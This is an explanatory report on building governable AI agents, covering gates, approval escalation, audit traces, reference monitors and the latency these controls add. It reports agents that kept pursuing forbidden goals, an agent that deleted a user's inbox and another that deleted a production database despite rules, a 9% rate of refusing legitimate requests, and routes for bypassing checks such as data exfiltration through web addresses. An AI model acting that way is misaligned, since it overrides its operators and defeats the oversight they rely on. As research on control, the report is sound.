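# Design-time controls for governable AI systems: costs and limits

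## What makes an AI system governable by design?

An AI system is governable when authorised people can set limits on what it does, see afterwards what it did, intervene while it works, and stop it. It is governable by design when those abilities are built into the system, rather than depending on users to follow a procedure or on the system to behave well. The subject has grown with AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next step and carries it out through tools such as a database query, an email or a payment. A chatbot's mistake produces bad advice that somebody still has to act on, whereas an agent can carry out the mistaken action itself.

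*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for company software, draws that contrast and describes two responses that do not work. If an organisation confines AI to giving advice, people remain the bottleneck. If it lets AI act without a framework, responsibility for the results becomes unclear. The paper recommends building safeguards into the architecture from the start, so that control becomes "a property of the system, not a discipline imposed on its users".

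A design-time control is a means of governing a system that engineers choose during design and build into its structure. It may still act while the system runs. For example, a rule that holds large payments for approval takes effect at runtime, but someone had to decide at the design stage that every payment would pass through it.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses "design-time" more narrowly, for architecture, narrow credentials and the choice of tools, and puts approval gates in a separate runtime layer. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that nobody can fully govern an agent at design time, because it may take a different path each time it performs the same task, leaving no single behaviour to verify. That is a good objection to relying on a single inspection before launch, but not to design-time controls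 in the wider sense, because somebody still has to build the engine that Kaptein and colleagues want to check each step at runtime.

An instruction in the model's prompt does not make a system governable by design. Telling an agent never to email customer data makes such emails rarer, but nothing blocks one if the model produces it anyway. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, distinguish systems that are "safer in expectation" from systems that are "controllable by design", meaning that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain them while they run. They gave 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction or stop condition, to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. The agent continued towards the forbidden goal in 63% of them, often after acknowledging the restriction. Adding publicly available safety skills to the agent lowered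 the figure only to 58%. Many of the tasks came from jailbreak techniques, so the figure combines failures to refuse with failures to obey a stop signal. The safeguards were also add-ons to the agent, and no separate component could block its actions. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well instructions work, and leaves open how well an enforced control would have worked.

### Governability and safety

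A system can be safe but hard to govern. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots, gives the example of a robot that avoids unsafe actions by refusing many of its tasks. The robot may harm nobody but leave no usable record and give people no timely way to intervene. If it refuses a task it should do, its operators cannot find out why or correct it on the spot.

Their experiment in simulated household rooms includes a similar case. One of the four systems was modelled on SayCan, an earlier robot planner in which a language model proposes actions and a scoring function estimates whether the robot can carry them out. In 25 scenarios with restricted actions, its rate of unauthorised actions was only 0.047, compared with 0.341 for a planner that considered only task completion. But it logged none of its decisions, so its audit score was zero. It also failed to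 detect any of the interventions a human supervisor made mid-task in another 25 scenarios. A planner with built-in checks committed no unauthorised actions, kept a complete record in the restricted-action scenarios and obeyed every intervention.

The planner's low violation rate was a matter of luck. The researchers had given a low feasibility score to actions outside its training, and those actions happened to overlap with the forbidden ones. With less overlap, it would have committed more violations, and nobody reading its logs would have noticed. The researchers wrote the simplified planners themselves, so the results are no guide to how real robots behave, but they do show that a machine can have a low violation rate with no oversight at all.

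Conversely, a governable system can do harm when its rules are wrong or when the people in charge give bad orders. Besanson (2026), who proposes an architecture for controlling agents in *SARC*, concedes that if a rule overlooks a class of harmful actions, the resulting system is "auditable against the wrong specification". Qin and colleagues count safety as one part of governability, but it is clearer to separate the two, because the ability to stop a system is useful only when its safety has failed.

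### From the reference monitor to "by design"

The engineering idea is more than fifty years old. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders out, but could not stop a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

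The panel set three requirements for such a mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the checker can switch off the check.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

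Anderson then applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs called on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the check did not always apply. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times. The panel concluded that, in general, security has "little chance" of working as a retrofit.

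An AI agent resembles that malicious user more than it resembles an outside attacker, because it has legitimate access and text planted in a document or web page can steer what it does. No one can verify a large language model line by line, so assurance has to come from a smaller component between the model and the world. *Agenra* (2026) describes a present-day version, a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs and whose core carries mathematical proofs written in the proof language Lean. The agent can request actions but cannot change the rules or issue approvals. The proofs cover only the checking. The monitor cannot enforce a rule the company forgot to write, and it will approve the wrong address if somebody has corrupted the address directory.

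Anderson's monitor checked one access at a time, but an agent's violation may lie in a sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a confidential database and sending an external email are each harmless alone, but an email sent after the database read may be a leak. A monitor for agents therefore has to keep track of earlier actions. Tallam (2026) considers a simple yes or no too crude, and proposes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a control should also be able to pause an action, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll it back.

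Sources disagree on whether a company can add all these controls to an agent it already has. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that it cannot, because most agent frameworks mix computation with outside effects so thoroughly that engineers would have to rebuild them. Qin and colleagues suggest that it can be done for opaque robot models by wrapping the model's output in an external rule checker and a logger. The answer depends on whether every action has to pass through the wrapper. An agent that can write and run its own code may bypass it, for example by writing a new function that sends email directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the middle position that the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after deployment.

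The phrase "by design" came through privacy law. Ann Cavoukian, then the privacy commissioner of Ontario, promoted "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build data protection into a system from the outset, and the European Union later wrote a version of it into its General Data Protection Regulation. "Secure by design" applies the same principle to security and places the burden on the software's maker instead of its customers. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) adds "governability by design" for systems that governments use.

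They also require that the people in charge be capable of using what the engineers give them, a condition the engineering literature tends to omit. Their example is Basel II, the international banking rules under which banks disclosed their internal risk models to regulators who often lacked the technical capacity to judge them. The 2008 financial crisis exposed the gap. By that standard, a log that nobody in the organisation can read does nothing to make a system governable, however complete it is.

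Governments had used the word earlier. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended five principles for military AI, including "governable", in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced their adoption in February 2020. The governable principle commits the department to building AI that fulfils its intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to keeping "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that there has to be a way to switch a system off.

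The Pentagon's definition of "governable" is narrower than the one above. It covers detecting problems and stopping the system. Auditability falls under a separate principle, "traceable", which deals mainly with methods, data sources and documentation. Neither principle mentions a record of what the system did at a given time and who allowed it.

### The main kinds of control

Designers have a fairly settled stock of controls to choose from:

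- Permission limits fix in advance which tools, data and credentials the system can use at all.
- A gate is a component that an action or output must pass before it takes effect, often by satisfying a predicate, a rule that a machine can evaluate as true or false.
- Escalation holds an action until a person decides on it.
- Stop mechanisms let an authorised person halt the system, and *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) asks that they be as quick to reach as an emergency stop button.
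- A trace is the system's own ordered record of its actions and of the checks made on them.
- Version records state which model, prompt, rules and tools were in force at the time of each action, so that an investigator can tell whether an upgrade changed the system's behaviour.

These controls depend on one another. Koch observes that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce when the agent already has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. If a gate leaves no trace, nobody can later show that it worked, and escalation is of little use if the person reviewing the request cannot see what led up to it.

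### A purchasing agent

Purchasing is a popular test case for these controls because the actions have prices and the rules are precise. Koch works through the example of an agent whose purchases above €5,000 need human approval, and Besanson tests a design on simulated procurement. The following example has a higher approval threshold than Koch's and adds a deadline.

A company runs an agent that compares suppliers and places orders. The agent's language model belongs to another firm, the provider, which runs it on its own computers. The company sends requests to the model and receives replies over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for communication between programs. For the company, this is an external model. The integrating system is everything the company has put around the model, including the prompts, supplier data, ordering tool and controls.

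Suppose a department asks for forty workstations. The integrating system sends the request and the suppliers' price lists to the external model, and the reply proposes an order for €62,000. Before the order leaves the company, a gate compares the amount with a threshold. Orders of €50,000 or more need a person's approval, so the gate holds this one and alerts an approver, who has 600 seconds to decide. The company chose that limit because suppliers start to withdraw their quotes after a longer wait, which costs the company money. An order for €12,000 would have passed the same gate without a person's approval. In both cases the trace records the request, the model's reply, the result of the check and any approver's decision.

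The company wrote the gate and can test it, change it or take it apart, but it sees only the text that the external model returns. The provider may update the model or serve a different one under the same name, and the version record will contain whatever name the provider reported.

This arrangement raises three questions. The first is how much of a burden the controls impose. Each check takes time, each record takes storage, somebody has to build and maintain the controls, and the gate will sometimes stop a valid order. The second is what the controls leave to people and documentation. The gate can compare €62,000 with €50,000, but it cannot determine whether €50,000 is the right threshold, whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, or whether the approver read the order before agreeing to it. The third is how much an auditor who examines the integrating system, and finds every gate working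 and every trace complete, has learned about the provider's model that proposed the order.

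## How do controls built into a system work?

Before a gate can hold a €62,000 order, somebody has to specify what the gate checks for, when it checks and what it does next. Besanson's SARC architecture provides a format for such rules. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. The state is the information the agent has, the action space is what it can do, and the reward is what it tries to maximise. For a company's agent, the reward may be a business target such as orders placed. A constraint is a limit that applies no matter how much reward the agent would gain by crossing it.

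### The parts of a rule

Every constraint in SARC has five fields. Besanson fills them in for a purchasing agent as follows:

- The source is the obligation behind the rule, here the requirement of human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.
- The class determines how strict the rule is. This one is an escalation constraint.
- The predicate is true if the agent is calling the tool that creates purchase orders and the amount is at least €50,000.
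- The verification point is the moment of the check, here before the order goes out.
- The response is to hold the order for up to 600 seconds while a purchasing manager decides, and to refuse it if nobody does.

Each rule must also include its operating point, the setting at which it triggers. For a rule about an amount of money, this is the threshold. For a rule that uses a fraud score, the designer must choose a cut-off, and a stricter one stops more fraud but also blocks more honest orders.

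SARC has three classes of constraint. A hard constraint forbids an action. In Besanson's sample specification, the supplier must have passed an identity check and must not be on a sanctions list. A soft constraint allows a breach but attaches a consequence. For example, the system slows down further orders when 24-hour spending reaches €475,000. An escalation constraint hands the decision to a person.

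A constraint's class limits where its check can go. Hard constraints belong at the pre-action gate, because a check that runs after a forbidden payment comes too late. An action-time monitor wraps the tool call while it runs and can interrupt it, for example when costs mount up. A post-action auditor compares the situation before and after the action. It can hold up the next step but cannot undo the action, so it suits soft constraints such as the spending limit. The escalation router sends a suspended action to the right person, stores the decision and returns it to the agent's program.

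### One order through the loop

Suppose the agent tries to order laptops for €60,000 from a supplier the company has used for years. The external model replies with a call to the ordering tool, with the amount and the supplier's number in fixed fields. The pre-action gate reads those fields and ignores the model's reasons for the purchase, so persuasive wording cannot change the result.

The gate first applies its hard constraints, and a breach of any of them would end the run. The €50,000 rule then triggers, and the router passes the order to the purchasing managers. What happens next depends on them:

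- If a manager approves the order, it goes on to the ordering tool.
- If a manager refuses, the agent has to make a new plan.
- If a manager changes the order, the gate checks the new version from the start. Read literally, the procedure would ask for approval again if the manager cut the order to €55,000, because that is still above the threshold.
- If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order and ends the run.

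Besanson insists on refusal as the default because automatic approval would disable the rule whenever the managers were overloaded. As a result, a good order can fail because no manager was available to approve it.

Even after the manager approves an order, the ordering tool rejects it if the supplier is unverified or sanctioned. Once the order has gone out, the post-action auditor adds its €60,000 to the last 24 hours' spending. If the total is over the limit, the auditor delays later orders, with a longer delay for a larger excess, up to about two and a half minutes. The system then writes a trace entry with the state before and after, the action, the rules it checked, their results, and the people and agents involved.

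The published pseudocode writes the trace entry only after an action has run, so an order that a manager refuses would appear in the router's records but not in the trace. Besanson's text calls for a record of every transition, so an implementer would have to add the missing trace entry.

The €50,000 rule also has a loophole, even if every component works perfectly. After a refusal, the agent plans again and could propose two orders of €30,000, each of which would pass. To catch this, the company needs a predicate that adds up related orders.

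### Where a rule can live

The €50,000 rule could be a sentence in the prompt, a check in the orchestration code that runs the agent, a check inside the ordering tool, or a limit in outside infrastructure, such as a gateway through which all orders leave the company. Besanson ranks these places in that order, from weakest to strongest. A model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Orchestration code works until the agent finds another route to the same result. If the ordering tool refuses an order, the agent cannot place it through that tool. A limit in outside infrastructure does not depend on the agent's own program.

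Models usually follow rules in their prompts. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to make it break company policies. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of cases. With the policy, it still did so in 13–15% of cases, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary users would provoke fewer violations, but a company that handles thousands of orders cannot accept a rule that fails this often when users try to get around it.

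The effect of prompt rules also varies between models. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of language models that help respond to security incidents, tested the same policy text on two models, with 200 runs per condition. The text slightly lowered GPT-5.2's violation rate and sharply raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's. All the violations broke approval rules. Enforcing the policy in code reduced risk for both models without reducing the share of tasks they covered.

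An agent can lose a prompt rule while it is working. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox. The same instruction had worked for weeks in a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier conversation to make room. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that during the compression the agent "lost my original instruction". She sent several messages telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she finally ran to the computer. An approval gate on the delete command would not have depended on the agent's memory.

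TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a more damaging case. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands. The company restored the database from a three-month-old backup. The agent later said it had ignored its rules, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. It is clearer that neither the agent's credentials nor the hosting platform stopped the deletion.

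Moving a rule into a tool helps only if the tool checks it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool permissive if it carries out any well-formed request. An airline's cancellation tool may check that a booking exists and then cancel it, even if the fare rules forbid this. The agent sees no error and reports success, but the database is now wrong. A self-enforcing tool also checks the fare rules and, if they forbid the cancellation, returns an error that the agent can respond to.

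Tallam goes further and uses the controls that companies already have in their networks, identity systems, devices and databases. One component uses information about the whole session to make the decision, and the others carry it out. An action proceeds only if every layer involved confirms it has done its part. The design is fail-closed, meaning a breakdown stops the action.

Putting the rules in the prompt as well is useful because an agent that knows about the €50,000 threshold will make fewer proposals that the gate has to stop. Besanson treats this as a gain in efficiency and relies on the gate for enforcement.

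### Why a penalty cannot replace a prohibition

Instead of using gates, a designer could subtract a large penalty from the agent's score whenever it breaks a rule. Besanson uses an example with two actions to show that no finite penalty can replace a prohibition in every case.

The agent chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a gamble. With probability p, the gamble breaks a hard rule and brings a penalty M. Otherwise it brings a gain G. Its average payoff is

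(1 − p)G − pM,

which is positive whenever

p < G/(G + M).

If a gamble earns €1,000 when no rule is broken and loses €99,000 when one is, it is profitable on average as long as the chance of a violation is below 1%. A gamble with a 0.5% chance earns €500 on average, so an agent that maximises its average score takes it every time and breaks the rule about once in 200 attempts. Raising the penalty to €999,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%, but a gamble with a 0.05% chance of a violation still earns €500 on average.

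The argument works because the designer has to set the penalty before knowing the probability. A designer who knew the chance was 0.5% could choose a penalty large enough to deter that gamble. But designers seldom know the probability of a rare violation, and Besanson adds that extremely large penalties make the reward signal numerically unstable.

A gate removes the gamble from the agent's options, so the size of the gain no longer matters. But the gate has to recognise the gamble before the outcome is known. A company that blocked every action with any chance of a violation would block almost everything, so someone has to decide which risks the rule covers.

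### Making the check impossible to skip

SARC works only if every action goes through the loop, which Besanson states as a requirement. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes an engine that enforces a similar requirement for software development in which people and AI agents share the planning, coding and reviewing.

Before an agent can start a task, such as fixing a bug, one or more validators evaluate it. Validators can be fixed programs or language models, and each returns "pass", "warn" or "blocker". The engine combines the verdicts according to a policy that the team chose in advance, such as a majority or unanimity. If the result is favourable, the engine issues a token, which is a record that names the task and carries the validators' signatures. The operation that starts tasks accepts only a valid token, and each token works once. An agent that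 tries to start a task without one gets an error.

A single blocker prevents the engine from issuing a token, however many other validators approve, and the task stops until a person deals with it. No agent can override a blocker. If validators raise only warnings but too few approve, the agent may try to repair the problem in a subtask, which has to follow the same rules. The original task then goes back to the validators. After a fixed number of failed repairs, the task also goes to a person.

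The engine also separates duties. In the standard two-stage setup, agents that write code have no tool for merging it into the product, and agents that review code have no tool for editing it. Only the finished work passes to the second stage, which a person has to start.

Prifti and colleagues prove that in a well-formed process, no task runs unless validators have evaluated it and their verdicts have produced its token. "Well-formed" means, among other things, that no two stages share a tool and that every task has at least one validator. The proof rests on three assumptions:

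- Agents cannot forge the validators' signatures. In the implementation, they have no access to the signing key.
- Agents can use only the tools that the infrastructure offers them in the current stage.
- Every validation, token, task start and halt goes through the engine, which logs it.

The researchers checked the core of the proof in Lean for a single run of the loop, but the extension to nested subtasks exists only on paper. A real installation is most likely to fail by violating the proof's assumptions. If an agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to reach the production server directly, for example, the second assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

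The guarantee also covers only whether a validation took place. The theorem holds even for the researchers' own bug-fixing process, in which one validator approves everything before work starts. They added that validator only to meet the requirement of having one, and they rely on a second validator to inspect the finished change.

A single validator can stop any task by returning "blocker", which is a problem if that validator is faulty. In a simulation with five validators, one that always returned "blocker" stopped all the good work under every voting policy. Validators that approved everything did less damage if the policy required unanimity. When three of the five approved everything and the other two were right 70% of the time, 2.2% of bad tasks got through. With four, 14.8% did. Prifti and colleagues accept this imbalance because a person can see a wrongly stopped task in the log and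 release it, whereas a bad task that passes may go unnoticed.

They also compared a method written in a prompt with the same method run as a process. The method was to fix a bug with the smallest possible change and leave unrelated files alone. Without the method, a coding agent solved 49.7% of 191 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the method in its prompt, it solved 49.2%. It solved 59.7% when a simple program checked each change against the method and sent violations back, and 60.7% with the full engine.

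The improvement therefore came from running the check and returning the work, and the tokens added nothing measurable. The engine ran in advisory mode in this test and never permanently stopped a task, so the experiment could not measure the value of a hard stop. A much weaker coding model could not fix the bugs even with the checks and the engine, and the engine brought no significant gain.

### Checking the trace without the model

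An auditor who wants to know whether a SARC system followed its rules needs two files, the specification and the trace. A program can compare them. For each recorded action, Besanson's checker tests whether

- the system evaluated every rule that applied to the action,
- it evaluated each rule at a point that suits the rule's class,
- it responded to every triggered rule as the specification requires, and
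- the entry identifies the people and agents behind the action, who must have had the authority for it.

The work grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of rules, so 1,000 orders and four rules give about 4,000 combinations to check. The auditor does not need the model, its prompts or the developers' help. The entry for the €60,000 order should show that the threshold rule triggered before the order went out and that the order went to a manager. If it showed that the rule triggered but the system only logged a warning, the checker would report a discrepancy.

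A trace can pass all four tests even if the rules are wrong. If somebody had typed the threshold as €500,000 instead of €50,000, the specification and the trace would still agree. The tests also do not recalculate the predicates. A faulty gate might record that the €60,000 order was below the threshold, and since no rule had triggered, there would be no response to check. For simple rules, an auditor can catch this error by repeating the comparison with the amount in the trace, but for a rule that relies on a fraud score, repeating the calculation may reproduce the error.

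An auditor also cannot confirm from the trace alone that it is complete. *The Two Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, in a system that checks only outgoing email. The agent can send confidential data out of the company by putting it in a web address and opening that address in the browser, and the email records will show nothing wrong. To rule out such routes, an auditor has to examine how the system connects the agent to its tools and the network. Outside records can also help, since a supplier's invoice with no matching order in the trace would show that some orders bypass the loop.

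### What the tests found

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 1,000 orders per run and 50 runs, each with a different random seed. The agent's reward was the total amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and spending of €475,000 or more within 24 hours was supposed to slow the agent down. The approval rule was a hard constraint in this test, although it is an escalation constraint in the worked example.

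One of the four baselines audited orders only afterwards, another filtered the model's text output, and a third put fixed rules for large orders in the orchestration code. The fourth used policy-as-code, in which a general-purpose engine evaluates machine-readable rules. The table shows the average number of breaches per 1,000 orders.

| Method | Large orders without approval | Orders over the spending limit | New suppliers without review |
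|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 |
| Rules in orchestration code | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 |
| Policy-as-code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 |

SARC allowed no hard violations, but neither did policy-as-code or the simple rules in the orchestration code. SARC's advantage was in the spending limit, which it breached 89.5% fewer times than policy-as-code. Besanson explains that the simulated SARC system slowed down after a completed order reached the limit, while the policy-as-code system had no such response. With the same response in the same place, policy-as-code would probably have done about as well. The test shows that it matters where designers put a response, and SARC contributes by making them declare one for every rule.

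The checker found no discrepancies in the 50 SARC traces. Those traces came from a system that was working correctly, so they barely test how well the checker detects faults. A harder test would be to plant errors in the traces and count how many the checker finds.

The result of zero for large orders also depends on a perfect gate. Besanson repeated the simulation with gates that sometimes missed a violation or failed to run. With a 5% miss rate and no other failures, 1.32 forbidden orders per 1,000 went through. With a 10% miss rate and a 5% failure rate, 3.66 per 1,000 did, still far below the 26.8 under auditing alone.

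The remaining violations appear to depend both on errors in the controls and on how often the opportunity for a violation arises, although Besanson concludes that they depend on the errors "rather than" on the frequency of opportunities. A gate with those two error rates lets through about 14.5% of forbidden orders, and 14.5% of 26.8 is 3.9, close to the simulated result. If the agent attempted twice as many forbidden orders, about twice as many would succeed. The simulation also spread the misses at random, whereas an attacker would look for cases that the gate fails to block.

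Reddy and colleagues tested gates on language models, using 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. With GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without an error message. They then added four gates that compared each proposed change with the booking records and the airline's policy. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with new random seeds. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

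Almost all of the gain came from the gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It triggered 161 times and was right every time. Another of the four gates was right only 5% of the times it triggered. Besanson's simulation of faulty gates covers violations that slip through, whereas most of the actions this gate stopped were permitted. The overall success rate still went up, so a company would have to measure each gate separately to notice the problem.

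An agent usually responds to a blocked tool call by trying something else. *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests rules about the order and number of tool calls, found that models repeated a blocked call in fewer than 1.1% of cases. They looked for another way to finish the task, which took more tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about six more than it did without enforcement, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B made about ten more.

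Reddy and colleagues built their gates to fail open, so if a gate crashes, the action goes ahead. They did this to keep bugs in the gates from blocking valid requests. Tallam's design fails closed, so a crash blocks the action. Failing open does little harm when an agent is looking up flight times, but if a purchasing gate failed open, the €60,000 order would go out without anyone's approval.

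## How much delay do the controls add?

A gate that works perfectly still makes the agent wait. Besanson writes the delay of one step in the agent's loop as a sum:

step delay = model call + check before the action + tool call + monitoring during the action + check after the action

The model call is usually the largest part of the delay. Besanson estimates that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds, while a tool call takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The total excludes the time a person takes to decide, which Besanson treats separately as a queue.

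The delay depends mainly on what does the checking. A rule written in code takes microseconds or milliseconds. A check by another language model usually takes seconds, although small specialised classifiers take only tens of milliseconds. A person takes minutes, or hours if nobody is at work. In the purchasing example, the gate lets the €12,000 order through after comparing two numbers, and no one would notice the delay. The €62,000 order waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, 200 times as long as a 3-second model call.

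### Rules written in code

*AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer. The layer checks each file access, shell command or database query against a policy, which took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 milliseconds at most. Reading a file or running a command typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the check adds little to the total time. But the test was small, and its 95th percentile is the same as its maximum, so it doesn't show how the policy engine performs when it is busy.

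*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a load test in which 32 agents worked on airline customer-service tasks at the same time. The median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's program. The difference is time spent sending the request and waiting inside the program, so most of the delay came from outside the rule engine. The average running time of a task changed by less than 7%. The checks are too quick to cause a change of several per cent, so any slowdown of that size more likely came from agents that had to find another way to do the task after a refusal, as *AgentLTL* reports.

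Rules about sequences could take longer to check as a run gets longer, because the monitor would have to search a growing history. Kaptein and colleagues avoid this by keeping a short summary of each task, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps so far. To enforce a rule against sending email after reading confidential data, the monitor needs only the first of these. The work per step then grows with the number of rules, not the length of the run. If a rule depends only on the agent's setup, such as which tools it has, the engine evaluates it only once, when the company registers the agent.

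Prifti and colleagues measured the delay from each part of their token-issuing engine. Applying the voting policy, verifying the process definition, and issuing or checking a token each took less than 50 microseconds. Adding an entry to the log took 127 microseconds, and saving a checkpoint, from which an interrupted session can resume, took 672 microseconds. A whole governed task took 33.3 milliseconds longer than the same task without the engine, or 1.1% of the duration of a 3-second model call.

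Running each operation once would take only about a millisecond in total, so a task must either repeat them many times or spend time on something the separate measurements missed. The researchers attribute most of the delay to writing logs and checkpoints to disk. They note that teams could leave these out if they do not need them, but a company that wants a trace needs the log.

The 1.1% figure covers only the engine's own work. To compare the time enforcement takes with the time models take, the researchers replaced the coding agent, the validators and the task classifier with stubs that return a ready-made answer at once. But in a real process the validators may be language models, and the agent has to wait for them too. Three validators that take 3 seconds each would add about 9 seconds if they ran one after another, or about 3 seconds if they ran in parallel. Even the parallel run would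 double the time of a 3-second model call.

Running validators in parallel cannot eliminate all of the delay. The standard two-stage process lists six validators for the coding stage. Some inspect the task before work starts and others inspect the finished change, so there would be two rounds of waiting even with unlimited computing power.

### Checks that call another model

Besanson recommends that a check should take no longer than a tool call, and calls a check that needs another language model call "structurally suspect", because it doubles the delay of the step and is as unpredictable as the model it is supposed to control. If a rule depends on the meaning of text, Besanson would train a small classifier in advance.

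Many developers use language models as checkers anyway, because some checks are hard to write as code. If a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", a coded rule can detect the command that deletes branches from the company's shared server, but it cannot determine whether the user meant those branches or only the copies on their own machine.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) measures the delay that such judgements add. The system intercepts an agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to the network. It decides the clear cases by rule and asks a language model about the rest. On ordinary bug-fixing tasks with no attack, the model made an average of 7.8 decisions per task, and the average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds, adding about 6 seconds per decision. Model fees rose by 38%, or less than half a US cent per task. A similar defence,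 AgentSentinel, called its model 63.7 times per task and made tasks take more than four times as long. A system with only coded rules added very little time.

Guard models, which are language models trained only to classify text as safe or unsafe, are much faster. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters take 50 to 90 milliseconds on a single graphics card. A guard model is slower if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two guard models with 8 billion parameters each. The one that writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds, while RealGuard, which reasons in its internal states, took 57 milliseconds and classified users' requests slightly more accurately.

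The fastest option in the study of harmful intent added about 4 milliseconds. It was a probe, a small program that reads the internal activity of the model already answering the user. A provider can install such a probe in its own model, but a company that receives only the model's text through an API cannot.

For safety classifiers in large deployed systems, companies mostly publish how much computing power the classifiers use. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier classifiers against jailbreaks increased its computing use by 23.7%, and that a two-stage design has reduced this to about 1%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of the company's launches. Neither figure measures delay, which also depends on when the classifier runs. A classifier that runs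 alongside the main model can use a lot of computing power without making anybody wait, but even a small one delays every answer if it has to finish before the main model starts.

The companies are vaguer about delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that having a classifier check its coding agent's actions may have a "small impact" on the speed of tool calls. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They monitor the added delay and concede that the design "sacrifices speed for security" compared with an unchecked agent, but they give no number. A company planning to use a model as a checker would therefore have to measure the delay on its own tasks.

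### The slowest requests

Most of these figures are averages or medians, which can differ greatly from the delays users experience when a system is busy. Al Shehri (2026), in *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, tested a gate for credit-card fraud detection. Before anything acts on the fraud model's output, the gate checks whether the output is well formed, whether its origin is on record and whether the transaction looks unlike the training data. The average delay was 3.74 milliseconds. Al Shehri then increased the number of simultaneous requests on a server with two processor cores, and the table gives the resulting delays in milliseconds.

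| Requests at once | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 66.5 | 116.9 |
| 16 | 34.6 | 277.1 | 448.6 |
| 64 | 102.6 | 586.2 | 837.7 |

The 99th percentile measures tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests. One request in 100 takes longer than this. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 64, the median delay became 26 times as long and the 99th percentile 121 times as long.

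This happened because the server was already at full capacity with one request at a time. It completed between 202 and 260 requests per second at every load tested, so additional requests only lengthened the queue. With 64 requests always in progress and 260 finishing every second, the average request must take 64/260 of a second, or about 246 milliseconds. That is more than twice the median at the same load, because a minority of very slow requests raises the average.

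The more checks a task includes, the more likely it is to be delayed by a slow one. If an agent takes 20 steps with two checks each, and each check independently has a 1% chance of being slow, about a third of tasks will include at least one slow check (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). In practice, slow checks tend to cluster at busy times, so fewer tasks would have one, but those that did would probably have several.

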